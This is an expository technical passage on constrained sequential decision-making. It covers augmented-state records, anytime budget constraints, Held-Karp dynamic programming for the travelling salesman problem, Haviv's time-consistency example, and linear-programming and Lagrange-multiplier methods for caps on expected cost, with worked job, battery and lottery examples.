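One can build records for complicated functions out of records for simple ones. Jones and Peet show that the sum or product of two forward separable functions needs at most the two lists side by side, and that applying a further function to the result adds nothing to the list. The constraints that needed a running record in the previous section have these records:

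| Constraint | Record | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on total cost | Total so far | Add the new cost |
| Cap on the range | Highest and lowest readings so far | Compare each with the new reading |
| Cap on hours in any three consecutive days | Hours on each of the last two days | Drop the older day and add today |
| Cap on the variance over one run | Sum of the readings and sum of their squares | Add the new reading and its square |
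| Cap on a bill with a peak charge | Charges so far and peak so far | Add to one and compare the other |
| Key before door | Whether the courier has the key | Change to "yes" on collecting it |
| Visit each site only once | Set of sites visited | Add the new site |

The two sums are enough for the variance because the squared deviations of $N$ readings from their mean add up to $Q - S^2/N$, where $S$ is the sum of the readings and $Q$ is the sum of their squares. (Jones and Peet divide by $T$ in a problem with $T + 1$ readings, so anyone who copies their formula should correct the count.)

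Sometimes the record needs an extra number for only part of the run. Jones and Peet test their method on a three-step problem in which a quantity starts at 10 and each action $u$ divides it by $u$. The cost depends on the final quantity and on $u_0^2 + u_1^2 + u_1u_2^2$. After the middle action, the record must hold both the sum so far and $u_1$, because the next term is $u_1u_2^2$. After the last action, the sum alone is enough. (The paper misprints the last update by squaring $u_1$.) The method matched the known minimum cost of 74.77 to three significant figures on a grid of 200 points for each quantity.

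### The whole history as a record

Some sufficient record always exists, because the record can be the entire history. Two histories with the same augmented state are then identical, so they permit the same continuations. Jones and Peet use this to prove that every function of the trajectory is forward separable. With $n$ numbers in the state, $m$ in the action and $T$ steps, the representation dimension is $T(n+m)$.

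This record is almost always useless in practice. When each history is a state of its own, no two histories share an entry, so backward induction saves no work. A worker with thirty jobs could arrive at the last one with any of $2^{29}$ histories, over half a billion, and the recursion would amount to listing every plan. For a battery scheduled in 48 half-hour steps, with one number for its charge and one for the action, the augmented state would contain 97 numbers. With 20 levels for each number, there would be about $10^{126}$ states.

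Jones and Peet therefore single out functions whose representation dimension does not grow with the horizon or with the size of the state and action, and call them *naturally forward separable*. All the functions in the table above qualify, with two exceptions. The set of sites visited does not qualify if it is recorded as a separate yes or no for each site, and the window cap does not qualify if the window lengthens with the horizon.

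However, the dimension is an imperfect guide to the work involved, which depends on how many different values the record can take at each step. The dimension varies with the choice of record, as Jones and Peet note, and it counts the numbers in the record but not the values each can take. For example, one could encode the set of visited sites as a single whole number, with one binary digit for each site. This would reduce the dimension to 1 but leave the table the same size.

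### The smallest sufficient record

The worker doesn't need to record the exact number of hours spent. At the third job, the entries for 0 and 2 hours are identical because the worker has time for one more job in both cases. The record only has to show whether two hours remain.

Two histories that reach the same state at the same time are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are lawful after both. In general, the *smallest sufficient record* is the current history's equivalence class.

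The class can serve as a record because the current class, the action and the next state determine the next class. Suppose $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent, and the same action then leads from both to the same next state. A continuation $c$ is lawful after the extended $h$ exactly when the action, the new state and $c$ together are lawful after $h$. Since $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent, this holds exactly when the same sequence is lawful after $h'$, which means that $c$ is lawful after the extended $h'$. The two extended histories are therefore equivalent.

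No coarser record is enough for every choice of rewards. Suppose a record has the same value after two histories that are not equivalent, each with some lawful completion. The two histories share an augmented state but permit different continuations. The constraint therefore still fails the continuation test, and the recursion returns the wrong plan for some rewards. Histories with no lawful completion don't cause this problem, because the recursion can discard them all.

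The three jobs need five classes, one fewer than the six entries in the table. The saving can be much larger. If the limit is forty hours and every remaining job takes at least five hours, then all totals from 36 to 40 hours spent belong to one class.

Listing the classes directly would require comparing the continuations of every pair of histories, which is the enumeration that dynamic programming is meant to avoid. Jones and Peet leave the search for a representation of the lowest dimension to future work. A practical approach is to start with a record that clearly suffices and merge any values that permit the same continuations. For rules about the order of events, the states of a finite automaton can serve as the record.

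### A household battery with a demand charge

In the small battery example from the previous section, the record only needs to contain the peak so far, because the ordinary recursion can handle the charges and credits. The last decision comes after two moves, when three pairs of level and peak are possible.

| Level | Peak so far | Best last move | Remaining cost, including the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
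| 0 | 0 | Stay | $0$ |
| 0 | $h$ | Rise | $h/2$ |
| $h$ | $h$ | Stay | $h$ |

At level 0, the right move now depends on the peak. One move earlier, the best cost from level $h$ is $-h + h/2 = -h/2$, achieved by falling to 0, and the best cost from level 0 with no peak is 0. At the start, rising therefore gives a total cost of $-h - h/2 = -\tfrac{3}{2}h$, and staying gives 0. The recursion finds the plan $(h, -h, h)$, which it missed without the record.

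Jones and Peet applied the same record to a house in Arizona with solar panels and a battery. They divided a day into 48 half-hour steps. At each step, the house draws from the grid what its appliances use, minus the solar power, plus what goes into the battery. Energy costs 6.33 cents per kilowatt-hour from 1:30 to 8:30 p.m. and 4.23 cents at other times. The bill also includes a demand charge proportional to the highest rate of draw during the expensive hours. The local utility, Salt River Project, supplied the data on prices, solar output and household use.

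The battery's specifications came from the Tesla Powerwall, with a capacity of 8 kilowatt-hours and a maximum charging and discharging rate of 4 kilowatts. The model includes an efficiency of 92%, but it multiplies charging and discharging by the same factor. Storing one kilowatt-hour from the grid therefore adds 0.92 to the battery, and removing that 0.92 delivers a full kilowatt-hour. The only loss in the model is a leak of about 1% a day, so the battery looks slightly better than it would be in practice.

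The augmented state has two numbers, the energy in the battery and the highest draw so far during the expensive hours. During those hours, the update keeps the larger of the recorded peak and the new draw, and at other times the peak stays the same. Energy charges accrue at each step, and the demand charge applies to the final recorded peak. With 20 levels for each number, the table has 400 states per step. Jones and Peet interpolated between the levels to reduce the error.

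In the resulting plan, the battery charges while energy is cheap and discharges while it is expensive. It also holds back enough energy to keep the draw from the grid constant throughout the expensive hours, so that no half hour sets a high peak. The peak was 0.7033 kilowatts, and the monthly cost was \$46.39, about \$0.98 (2%) less than with an earlier method by Kamyar and Peet on a similar problem. Jones and Peet did not report the cost for a house with no battery, so the comparison shows the gain from a better algorithm but not whether the battery pays for itself.

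The dollar figures are also hard to check. Jones and Peet list a demand price of \$3.364 per kilowatt in the 2017 version and \$0.2973 in the 2018 version, but the costs and peaks for known solar output are identical in both, so at least one of the listed prices is probably wrong. The discrepancy does not affect the argument for using the peak as a record.

Jones and Peet then made the solar output random, with each value depending on the one before it. This adds the current output to the state, because it helps to predict the next. In the 2018 version they used a coarser grid of 10 levels, and one simulated day had a peak of 1.058 kilowatts and a cost of \$47.72. Both figures are higher than in the deterministic case, but the solar data and the grid were different, so the gap does not measure the effect of uncertainty. For a fairer comparison, Jones and Peet gave the deterministic algorithm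 the same simulated solar output in advance, and it did better, as one would expect.

### A budget that must hold at every step

The battery's record could be worked out from the states and actions. When costs are random, the policy has to keep track of the costs themselves. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the *anytime constraint*, which requires the cumulative cost to stay within a budget $B$ at every step with probability one:

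$$\mathbb{P}\left[\, c_1 + \dots + c_k \le B \text{ for every } k \,\right] = 1.$$

The words "at every step" matter because costs can be negative. A car may burn more than a tankful over a long trip if it refuels on the way, but it cannot run on fuel that the driver will buy later.

Policies that ignore past cost can do arbitrarily badly under this constraint. McMahan and Zhu prove this with a problem that has one state, two actions and two steps. At the first step, each action costs either $B$ or 0 with equal probability and earns nothing. At the second step, one action costs $B$ and earns $x$, while the other costs and earns nothing. A policy that can depend on the first cost takes the profitable action only if that cost was 0, so it earns $x/2$ on average and never exceeds the budget.

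A policy that ignores the first cost must take the profitable action with the same probability $p$ in both cases. It then spends $2B$ with probability $p/2$. The constraint therefore requires $p = 0$, so the policy earns nothing. The loss is $x/2$, and $x$ can be arbitrarily large. Remembering the earlier state and action would not help, because neither contains any information about the cost.

Capping the average cost instead does not solve the problem. With $p = 1/2$, the expected total cost is exactly $B$, but the policy spends $2B$ in a quarter of runs. Lowering the cap to $B/2$ prevents the overspending only by forcing $p$ to 0, which gives up the whole reward.

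The record that works is the cumulative cost. Pairing each state with every real number would give an infinite table, however, so McMahan and Zhu first work out which pairs can occur. They do this forwards:

1. The list for the first step contains only the starting state with a total of 0.
2. For each pair on the current list, find the actions that are certain to keep the total within the budget, whichever of their possible costs occurs.
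3. For each of those actions, add every next state and new total that it could produce to the list for the next step.
4. Repeat until the last step.

If each action has finitely many possible costs, all the lists are finite, and the ordinary recursion can run backwards over them to assign the values. In the two-step example, the list for the second step has the totals 0 and $B$. The profitable action is allowed only at a total of 0, so the value is $x$ at that total and 0 at $B$. The value at the start is their average, $x/2$.

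The forward pass can add pairs that turn out to be dead ends, because it checks only the next cost. A driver might reach a town with one litre left and find that every road out needs two. Such a pair has no allowed actions, so the backward pass gives it the value $-\infty$ and avoids the actions that could lead to it. If every state always has an action with zero cost, there are no dead ends, and the lists contain exactly the pairs that lawful policies can reach.

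McMahan and Zhu prove that the value of each pair equals the best expected reward still available to a policy that remembers the entire history and stays within the budget. Keeping only the total therefore doesn't reduce the best achievable expected reward. They work backwards to show that the reward is the highest possible and forwards to show that the costs stay within the budget.

The best reward can jump when the budget changes only slightly. For example, the best reward from three jobs is 9 with a budget of four hours, but 7 with a minute less. McMahan and Zhu show that such jumps are a general feature of anytime constraints and conclude that the linear programs that work for average costs do not work here.

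Randomising brings no benefit under an anytime constraint. Any randomised policy that satisfies the constraint can be made deterministic by always choosing, after each history, whichever of its possible actions has the highest expected reward from then on. The expected reward does not fall, because the highest value in a set is at least as large as any average of the set. Every history that the new policy can produce was also possible under the old one, and none of those exceeded the budget, so the new policy also satisfies the constraint. The argument fails for a cap on average cost, because always taking the most rewarding action can raise the average above the cap.

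The work grows with the number of different totals. Let $H$ be the number of steps, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $n$ the largest number of possible costs for an action, and $D$ the largest number of different totals at any step. The recursion takes time proportional to $HS^2AnD$, and the policy takes space proportional to $HSD$. The number $D$ can grow exponentially with $H$, and the exact problem is NP-hard, so long problems may need rounding.

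If the probabilities are unknown, McMahan and Zhu show that one can run any standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the pairs of state and total. The policy it eventually learns satisfies the constraint, but they leave open how to avoid violations during learning.

### Visiting each site once

Some constraints need a large record that can't be made smaller. An example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that starts at a base city, visits every other city "once and only once" and returns to the base (Bellman, 1962, *Dynamic Programming Treatment of the Travelling Salesman Problem*). Held and Karp proposed simple recursions for this problem and two others in *A dynamic programming approach to sequencing problems* (1961; journal version 1962), and the method is now named after them.

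The record is the set $S$ of sites visited so far, including the current site $k$. Write $f(S,k)$ for the shortest distance that completes the tour from there, and $d(k,m)$ for the distance from $k$ to $m$. If site 1 is the base, the recursion is

$$f(S,k) = \min_{m \notin S} \{\, d(k,m) + f(S \cup \{m\}, m) \,\},$$

and once $S$ contains every site, $f(S,k) = d(k,1)$.

The saving comes from not recording the order of the visits. A courier who went from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and one who went from 1 to 3 to 2 to 4 have visited the same sites and are now in the same place, so the best way to finish is the same for both, and the recursion computes it only once. With ten sites visited between the base and the current site, more than 3.6 million orders share a single entry.

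The record must include every visited site, though. Two couriers at the same place who have visited different sets of sites also have different sites left, so no completion of the tour is valid for both. Each visited set therefore forms its own class, and the visited set is the smallest sufficient record.

For $n$ sites, MIT's *Node Covering* gives storage proportional to $n2^n$ and running time proportional to $n^2 2^n$. At 20 sites, $n2^n$ is about 21 million entries. Since the base is fixed, a program needs to store only about 5 million, one for each combination of a set of other sites and a current site in that set. Checking every tour would require comparing 19!, or about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$, orderings.

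Each extra site slightly more than doubles the table, so the method soon becomes impractical. At 30 sites, $n2^n$ is about 32 billion. Held and Karp acknowledged that solving large problems directly by dynamic programming was not practical. In 1962, R. H. Gonzales used dynamic programming to solve instances of up to 10 cities on an IBM 1620 computer, according to a bibliography from the University of Waterloo. The MIT text, also written when memory was scarce, gives a limit of about 15 sites. A table for 20 sites now fits easily in a laptop's memory, but better hardware raises the limit by only a few sites.

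### How records go wrong

A record can contain enough information to check the constraint today but not enough to update the record for tomorrow. Suppose a worker may work at most 12 hours in any three consecutive days. The total for the previous two days is enough to decide how long the worker may work today, but it cannot be updated for tomorrow because it does not show how many of those hours are about to drop out of the window. For example, a worker who did 8 hours and then 0 has the same total as one who did 0 and then 8. If both work 4 hours today, the first may work 8 hours tomorrow and the second may not work at all.

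One can catch such omissions by trying to write the update as a function of only the current state, the action, the latest outcome and the old record. If the formula needs anything else, the record is incomplete. On a small instance, one can also list every trajectory, find the best lawful one by hand and compare it with the recursion's answer.

Another error is to use a record that the policy cannot observe when it has to act. The recursion will still produce a table, but nobody can follow it. In McMahan and Zhu's two-step example, suppose that the first cost becomes known only after the second action. The table still shows a value of $x/2$, but a policy that cannot see the cost can guarantee no more than 0. A household without its own meter has the same difficulty if its peak appears only on the monthly bill. For a cap on total cost, a cautious remedy is to record the largest total consistent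 with the observations so far. This keeps the policy within the cap but forbids some actions that would have been safe.

The timing of the update can also be wrong. In McMahan and Zhu's procedure, the policy chooses an action using the total cost from earlier steps, and the total is updated only after the action's cost occurs. The total therefore excludes the cost of the action being chosen, so checking that it is within the budget does not show that the action is allowed.

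In the three-job example, suppose a program lets the worker accept a job whenever the hours already spent are at most 4. The worker can then accept the first job with 0 hours spent and the second with 3, which brings the record to 5 and breaks the limit. The recursion gives this plan a value of 12, which looks better than the correct 9. The check should add the hours of the job on offer before comparing the total with the limit. If an action uses a random amount of the limited resource, the check should use the largest possible amount.

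## Constraints on an average over trajectories

A running record works when it shows at the last step whether the trajectory satisfies the constraint. A cap on expected cost applies to the average over trajectories, so the record of one trajectory doesn't show whether the cap is met. In the earlier example, a coin flip sends the driver to one of two roads with toll shortcuts, and the average toll must not exceed 0.5. Suppose the state records the toll paid so far. If the final table assigns $-\infty$ to a total of 1, the recursion rules out both shortcuts, although the cap permits either one alone. If the table accepts a total of 1, the recursion allows both, and the driver pays 1 on every trip. Neither entry is right, because whether the driver may take the shortcut on one road depends on the plan for the other.

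Backward induction chooses the action for each state separately. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015) point out in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* that constraints on probabilities tie those choices together, so backward induction may return a policy that violates the constraints.

Planning for all branches at once makes the recursion work again. In *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, Carpentier, Chancelier, Cohen and colleagues (2010) take the whole probability distribution over physical states as the state. Given a policy, that distribution evolves deterministically, and its expected cost can be checked at the last step. At the fork, the driver's state is "north with probability ½, south with probability ½". The decision is a pair of probabilities $p_N$ and $p_S$ of taking each shortcut, and the cap is $(p_N + p_S)/2 \le 0.5$. But even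 two physical states have infinitely many distributions, and Carpentier et al. call the resulting equation intractable in practice.

Other methods need less computation and find the best policy as judged from the start. Researchers disagree about whether that policy still makes sense partway through a trajectory.

### Haviv's example

Moshe Haviv published the standard example in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). Chong, Miller and Adaska reproduce it with the same numbers in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). A process starts in state $x$ and runs forever. With probability 0.5 it moves into chain 1, where a *chain* is a group of states that the process never leaves once it enters. Otherwise it moves to state $y$, the only state with a choice of action. Action $a$ leads to chain 2, and action $b$ leads to chain 3. Each chain contains some bad states,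 and the expected long-run share of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125.

| Chain | How the process enters it | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By chance, from $x$ | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Action $a$ at $y$ | 10 | At most 0.05 |
| 3 | Action $b$ at $y$ | 20 | 0.1 |

From $x$, a policy that picks $b$ has an expected share of $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$, which breaks the cap. A policy that picks $a$ meets the cap and earns 5 per step on average. If the process starts at $y$ under the same cap, $b$ has a share of 0.1, which is allowed, and earns 20, while $a$ earns 10. So $b$ is the best action when the process starts at $y$ but is not allowed when it reaches $y$ from $x$, even though the actions and possible futures are the same in both cases.

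This structure is common. Misra and colleagues (2023) observe in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* that it arises whenever a system must reach a target while limiting the probability of entering an unsafe region, since a trajectory can end in either place. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) treats such tasks as constrained problems with several chains.

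### The principle or the constraint

Chong and colleagues keep Bellman's principle by letting the cap change along the way. Trajectories that enter chain 1 contribute $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ to the expected share, which leaves 0.025 of the 0.125. The process reaches $y$ only half of the time, so the share from $y$ onward can be as high as $0.025/0.5 = 0.05$. Under that residual cap, $a$ is the best action at $y$, and the original policy is still optimal there. More generally, if a policy reaches $y$ with probability $p$ and has an average cost of $w$ on the other branches, a cap of $d$ on the long-run average leaves

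$$d_y = \frac{d - (1-p)\,w}{p}.$$

(For a cap on a total, one must also subtract the cost incurred before $y$.)

The pasting argument proves this version of the principle, because any continuation from $y$ that stays within $d_y$ can replace the original one without violating the cap.

Chong and colleagues give a different proof, based on a multiplier, but Haviv's example does not meet its assumptions. The proof requires the long-run average of the reward, plus the multiplier times the unused part of the cap, to be the same in every chain that the policy can enter. Chain 1 earns nothing and exceeds the cap, so its average is zero or negative for any nonnegative multiplier. Chain 2 earns 10 and stays under the cap, so its average is at least 10. The residual cap of 0.05 is still correct, because it follows from the arithmetic and the pasting argument alone.

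Chong and colleagues admit that Haviv would probably not accept the residual cap as an answer, because he blamed the form of the constraint. They support him with their own example. A person wins a lottery with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and can then squander the money or save it. Someone who loses can buy a yacht or not. The expected share of time spent broke must not exceed 0.3. The figures below are from *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015), which treats the share as a probability of bankruptcy.

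| Lottery | Choice | Reward | Share of time broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win | Save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose | Buy the yacht | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose | Do not buy it | 10 | 0.2 |

A policy that never buys the yacht leaves 0.1 of the cap unused after a loss, and the winning branch can use that slack. Because winning is so rare, the residual cap for a winner is large:

$$\frac{0.3 - 0.2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon} = 0.2 + \frac{0.1}{\varepsilon}.$$

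Once this reaches 1, a winner may squander everything. Chong and colleagues find that squandering is optimal when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/11. That condition is sufficient, but with these figures squandering is already permitted at $\varepsilon = 1/8$. The winner's ruin is acceptable only because winning was unlikely, which Chong and colleagues concede makes the form of the constraint problematic.

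Chow and Pavone solve the case $\varepsilon = 0.1$ by assigning a risk threshold to each branch, and report that the best policy is to save after a win, with an expected reward of 12. This is a mistake, because squandering after a win has a risk of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$, which is within the cap, and an expected reward of 14.

### Other constraints for the same concern

Haviv's preferred remedy is a *sample-path constraint*, which requires the long-run share of bad states to stay within the cap on every trajectory, with probability one. Ross and Varadarajan had already studied such constraints for problems with several chains in *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint* (1991). In the lottery example, the constraint forbids squandering, however likely a win is, and forbids losers from buying a yacht. A policy then satisfies the constraint from the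 start exactly when it satisfies it from every state it can reach, so the conflict between $x$ and $y$ cannot arise.

In Haviv's own problem, however, no policy satisfies the sample-path constraint, because half of all trajectories enter chain 1, where the share is 0.2 regardless of the action at $y$, above the cap of 0.125. Haviv noted this but did not resolve it. Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only what the decision can influence, which here means applying the cap to chains 2 and 3 separately and exempting chain 1. Action $b$ is then allowed from both $x$ and $y$, but its expected share from $x$ is still 0.15, so this remedy replaces the original cap with a weaker one.

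The choice depends on what the cap is for. Suppose an operator runs thousands of identical machines and has enough repair crews for 12.5% of them to be in a bad state at once. The average is then the real limit, and the machines at $y$ have to take action $a$ because half of the fleet is in chain 1. If the cap is meant to protect one person from ruin, an average is not enough, because safety in other lives the person might have had does not protect them in the one they have.

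*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) offers a compromise. It limits the expected future cost after every history that the policy can produce. The limit can differ from state to state, so a modeller could loosen it where some cost is unavoidable. Under these constraints, the best action in a state can depend on how the process got there. In the paper's example, a process starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability and moves to $s_3$, where one action gives a reward of 1 at a cost of 1 and the other gives no reward and has no cost. The limit on expected future cost is 0 at $s_1$ and 1 at $s_2$ and $s_3$. A policy that doesn't take the starting state into account can never use the rewarding action, because that would break the limit at $s_1$, but a policy that does can use it after starting in $s_2$.

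Gan and Mandal prove that it is NP-hard to find even an approximately optimal *stationary* policy, one that uses the same action probabilities whenever it is in the same state. But for policies with memory, they give a polynomial-time method for computing a nearly optimal policy that exceeds each limit by at most a chosen tolerance.

### Time consistency

Haviv's example violates *time consistency*. Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, states this property as the requirement that optimal decisions at a state should not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. Formally, if a policy is optimal for the problem posed at one time, then after any history up to a later time, the rest of the policy must be optimal for the problem posed at that later time. In the example, the process can no longer enter chain 1 once it is at $y$,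 yet chain 1 is the only reason to avoid $b$.

Whether the plan is consistent depends on the cap used in the later problems. Carpentier and his co-authors find the plan inconsistent when the cap stays unchanged, but they describe leaving it unchanged as a naive modelling choice. With the residual cap, the same plan is consistent. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) therefore adds the level of the cap to the state and lets the policy set how much of it each branch receives.

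A controller that re-solves with the unchanged cap can exceed that cap on average. Starting at $x$, it plans to take $a$, but if it re-solves at $y$ with the same cap of 0.125, it switches to $b$. Each plan meets the cap when the controller makes it, but the controller's expected share from $x$ is 0.15, which is above the cap.

An inconsistent plan can also require deliberate waste. In an example by Chow and Pavone, the first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. One policy then adds a cost of 10 in either case, so the total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. The other adds 20 if the first step cost 0 and 10 if it cost 10, so the total is always 20. If the variance must stay below 25, only the second policy is allowed, although its average cost is higher. When the first step costs 0, this policy adds 10 more than necessary to keep the total at 20.

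Shapiro adds that it may still be possible to carry out an inconsistent policy. He also shows that a recursion does not guarantee consistency. In one of his problems, the recursion works only after certain thresholds are fixed at the start, and their best values depend on every scenario, including those that later become impossible. The same is true of the multiplier in the multiplier method.

### A linear program over frequencies

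Two standard methods find the best policy for an average cap from a given start. Gan and Mandal cite the work of Eitan Altman for both, and his book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is a standard reference. One method drops the recursion and solves for the frequency of each action in each state:

1. Create a variable $\rho_t(x,a)$ for the probability that the process is in state $x$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$. Each must be at least zero.
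2. Make the variables agree with the starting probabilities $\mu(x)$ and the transition probabilities $P_t$:

$$\sum_a \rho_1(x,a) = \mu(x), \qquad \sum_a \rho_{t+1}(x',a) = \sum_{x,a} P_t(x' \mid x,a)\,\rho_t(x,a).$$

3. Add the cap on expected cost, $\sum_{t,x,a} c_t(x,a)\,\rho_t(x,a) \le B$.
4. Maximise the expected reward, $\sum_{t,x,a} r_t(x,a)\,\rho_t(x,a)$.
5. Recover the policy by dividing each frequency by the total for its state:

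$$\pi_t(a \mid x) = \frac{\rho_t(x,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho_t(x,a')}.$$

In states with a total of zero, the policy may do anything, because the process never reaches them.

The objective and constraints are all linear, so ordinary linear-programming software can solve the problem. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps, the problem has $TSA$ variables and $TS + 1$ constraints, not counting the requirement that no variable be negative.

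Every policy, even one that depends on the whole history, has frequencies that satisfy the equations in step 2. Conversely, the policy from step 5 reproduces the frequencies it was built from. It matches them at the first step, and if it matches them at step $t$, the equations imply that it matches them at step $t+1$. Expected reward and expected cost depend only on these frequencies, so a policy that depends only on the current state and time can do as well as any other. This was not true under an anytime constraint. It is also not true when the cap is on something that isn't a sum over steps, such as the probability of ever failing, unless the state is first extended to record the relevant history, such as whether a failure has occurred.

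Working with frequencies also simplifies the problem studied by El Chamie and Açıkmeşe, whose constraints cap the probability of each state at each time. These caps are linear in $\rho$, so the linear program solves the problem exactly if the starting distribution is known. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe instead write the problem in terms of the action probabilities, which the constraints multiply together across steps, and they conclude that even finding a policy that satisfies the constraints can be hard. They offer an efficient method that guarantees a minimum reward. This method is useful when the starting distribution is unknown, because its policy does not depend on where the process starts.

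With an infinite horizon and discounting, one variable for each state and action is enough, and some stationary policy is optimal. For a long-run average, requiring the flow into each state to equal the flow out of it works only if the process cannot end up in separate chains. In Haviv's example, those equations would allow a solution in which the process spends all its time in chain 3, with a reward of 20 and a share of 0.1, as if it could avoid chain 1. When separate chains are possible, the program needs more variables to track how the starting probability divides among them.

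### Three jobs in an average of four hours

The worker's limit is now an average of four hours over many lists of the same three jobs. The only state at each step is the job on offer, so the frequencies reduce to the probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ of accepting each job. The linear program is

$$\max\; 7p_1 + 5p_2 + 4p_3 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 3p_1 + 2p_2 + 2p_3 \le 4, \quad 0 \le p_i \le 1.$$

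The second job earns the most per hour, at 2.5, followed by the first at 7/3 and the third at 2. The worker should always accept the second job, which leaves an average of two hours. The first job takes three, so the worker accepts it with probability 2/3 and always declines the third. The expected total is

$$5 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 7 = \tfrac{29}{3} \approx 9.67.$$

Under a strict limit of four hours, the best total was 9. The extra 0.67 comes from being allowed to exceed four hours on some lists. This plan takes five hours two times in three and two hours otherwise, so a worker who must leave after four hours could not use it.

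### A price outside and a recursion inside

The *multiplier method* keeps backward induction and moves the cap into the reward. For a price $\lambda \ge 0$ per unit of cost, the recursion is

$$V^\lambda_t(x) = \max_a \{\, r_t(x,a) - \lambda c_t(x,a) + \mathbb{E}[V^\lambda_{t+1}(x')] \,\}.$$

No constraint remains, so the original state is sufficient again. The full procedure has an outer search for the price:

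1. Check that some policy meets the cap, by running an ordinary recursion that minimises expected cost and ignores the reward. If the minimum exceeds $B$, stop.
2. Choose a price and run the recursion above.
3. Calculate the expected cost of the resulting policy. If it exceeds $B$, raise the price. If it is below $B$, lower the price, but not below zero.
4. Repeat until the price settles. If two policies tie at that price, one above the cap and one below it, mix them so that the average cost is exactly $B$.

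The search can use bisection because raising the multiplier $\lambda$ never raises the expected cost of the best policy. Suppose a policy with expected reward $R$ and expected cost $C$ is best at $\lambda$, and a policy with $R'$ and $C'$ is best at $\lambda' > \lambda$. Then $R - \lambda C \ge R' - \lambda C'$ and $R' - \lambda' C' \ge R - \lambda' C$. Adding these inequalities gives $(\lambda' - \lambda)(C - C') \ge 0$, so $C' \le C$.

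Each price also gives an upper bound on what any lawful policy can earn. If the process starts at $x_1$, the bound is

$$g(\lambda) = V^\lambda_1(x_1) + \lambda B.$$

A feasible policy has expected cost at most $B$, so adding $\lambda \ge 0$ times the difference between $B$ and that cost cannot lower its score. The highest adjusted score that any policy can reach, $g(\lambda)$, is therefore an upper bound on the score of every feasible policy. The best $\lambda$ gives the lowest bound.

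For the three jobs, the recursion accepts a job when its reward exceeds the price of its hours:

| Price per hour | Jobs accepted | Hours | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | All three | 7 | 16 |
| Between 2 and 7/3 | First and second | 5 | 12 |
| Between 7/3 and 5/2 | Second | 2 | 5 |
| Above 5/2 | None | 0 | 0 |

The search settles at a price of 7/3 because the hours jump from 5 to 2 there. At that price, the worker declines the third job, which scores $4 - 14/3 = -2/3$, and accepts the second, which scores $1/3$. The first job scores 0, so accepting and declining it tie. The bound is $g(7/3) = 1/3 + 28/3 = 29/3$, which the linear program attains. Choosing the five-hour plan with probability 2/3 and the two-hour plan with probability 1/3 gives the same policy as before.

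The Lagrange multiplier is also the rate at which the best average total rises as the cap is relaxed. Between two and five hours, each extra hour of average time adds 7/3 to that total, so lowering the cap from four hours by one minute reduces it by about 0.04. Under the strict limit, the same one-minute reduction lowered the best total from 9 to 7.

### Duality and randomisation

*Duality* holds when the lowest bound $g(\lambda)$ equals the best reward achievable by a policy that meets the cap. If there are finitely many states, actions and steps, and policies may randomise, the problem is a linear program, so duality holds whenever some policy meets the cap. Problems with infinitely many states or actions usually need an additional condition, such as the existence of a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the cap. Misra and colleagues treat the search as a zero-sum game in which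 one player chooses a policy to raise the priced total and the other chooses a price to lower it. When the probabilities are unknown, a learning system can adjust the price from experience.

A graph of expected reward against expected hours shows why randomisation matters. Without randomisation, the worker's policies are separate points, including (2, 5), (4, 9) and (5, 12). Mixing policies fills in the space between them. A penalty per hour can select only points on the upper edge of the filled shape, and that edge runs straight from (2, 5) to (5, 12). At four hours the edge has a height of 9.67, so no penalty selects the plan that does the second and third jobs for a reward of 9, although it is the best plan at four hours that does not randomise.

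A program that raises the time penalty until a single non-random plan fits within four hours therefore returns the second job alone, for a total of 5. For the same reason, the method does not solve the problem with a strict four-hour limit, where randomising doesn't help. The bound of 9.67 still holds there, but no policy that meets the limit reaches it.

With one cap, an optimal policy needs to randomise at no more than one state and time, and only between two actions, as the worker does at the first job. This is because a linear program always has an optimal solution with no more positive variables than constraints. This program has one constraint for each state and time, plus the cap. Every state and time that the policy reaches needs at least one positive variable, which leaves at most one extra. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996), extend this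 kind of result to discounted problems with infinite horizons, where some optimal policies randomise along any trajectory no more often than there are constraints. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* gives a similar limit for rewards and costs with different discount factors.

Randomisation also changes the best policy in the lottery example, which Chong and colleagues solved without it. Buying the yacht adds 10 to the reward and 0.2 to the share of time broke, or 50 per unit of risk. Squandering adds 20 and 0.95, or about 21 per unit. The slack in the constraint should therefore be used to buy the yacht. With a 0.1 chance of winning, the best policy saves after every win and buys the yacht after about 64% of losses. It earns 17.75, compared with 14 for the policy that squanders.

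So winners no longer ruin themselves, but Haviv's objection still applies. If losing were certain, the cap would allow the yacht only half the time, but here losers may buy it more often because they would have been very safe if they had won.

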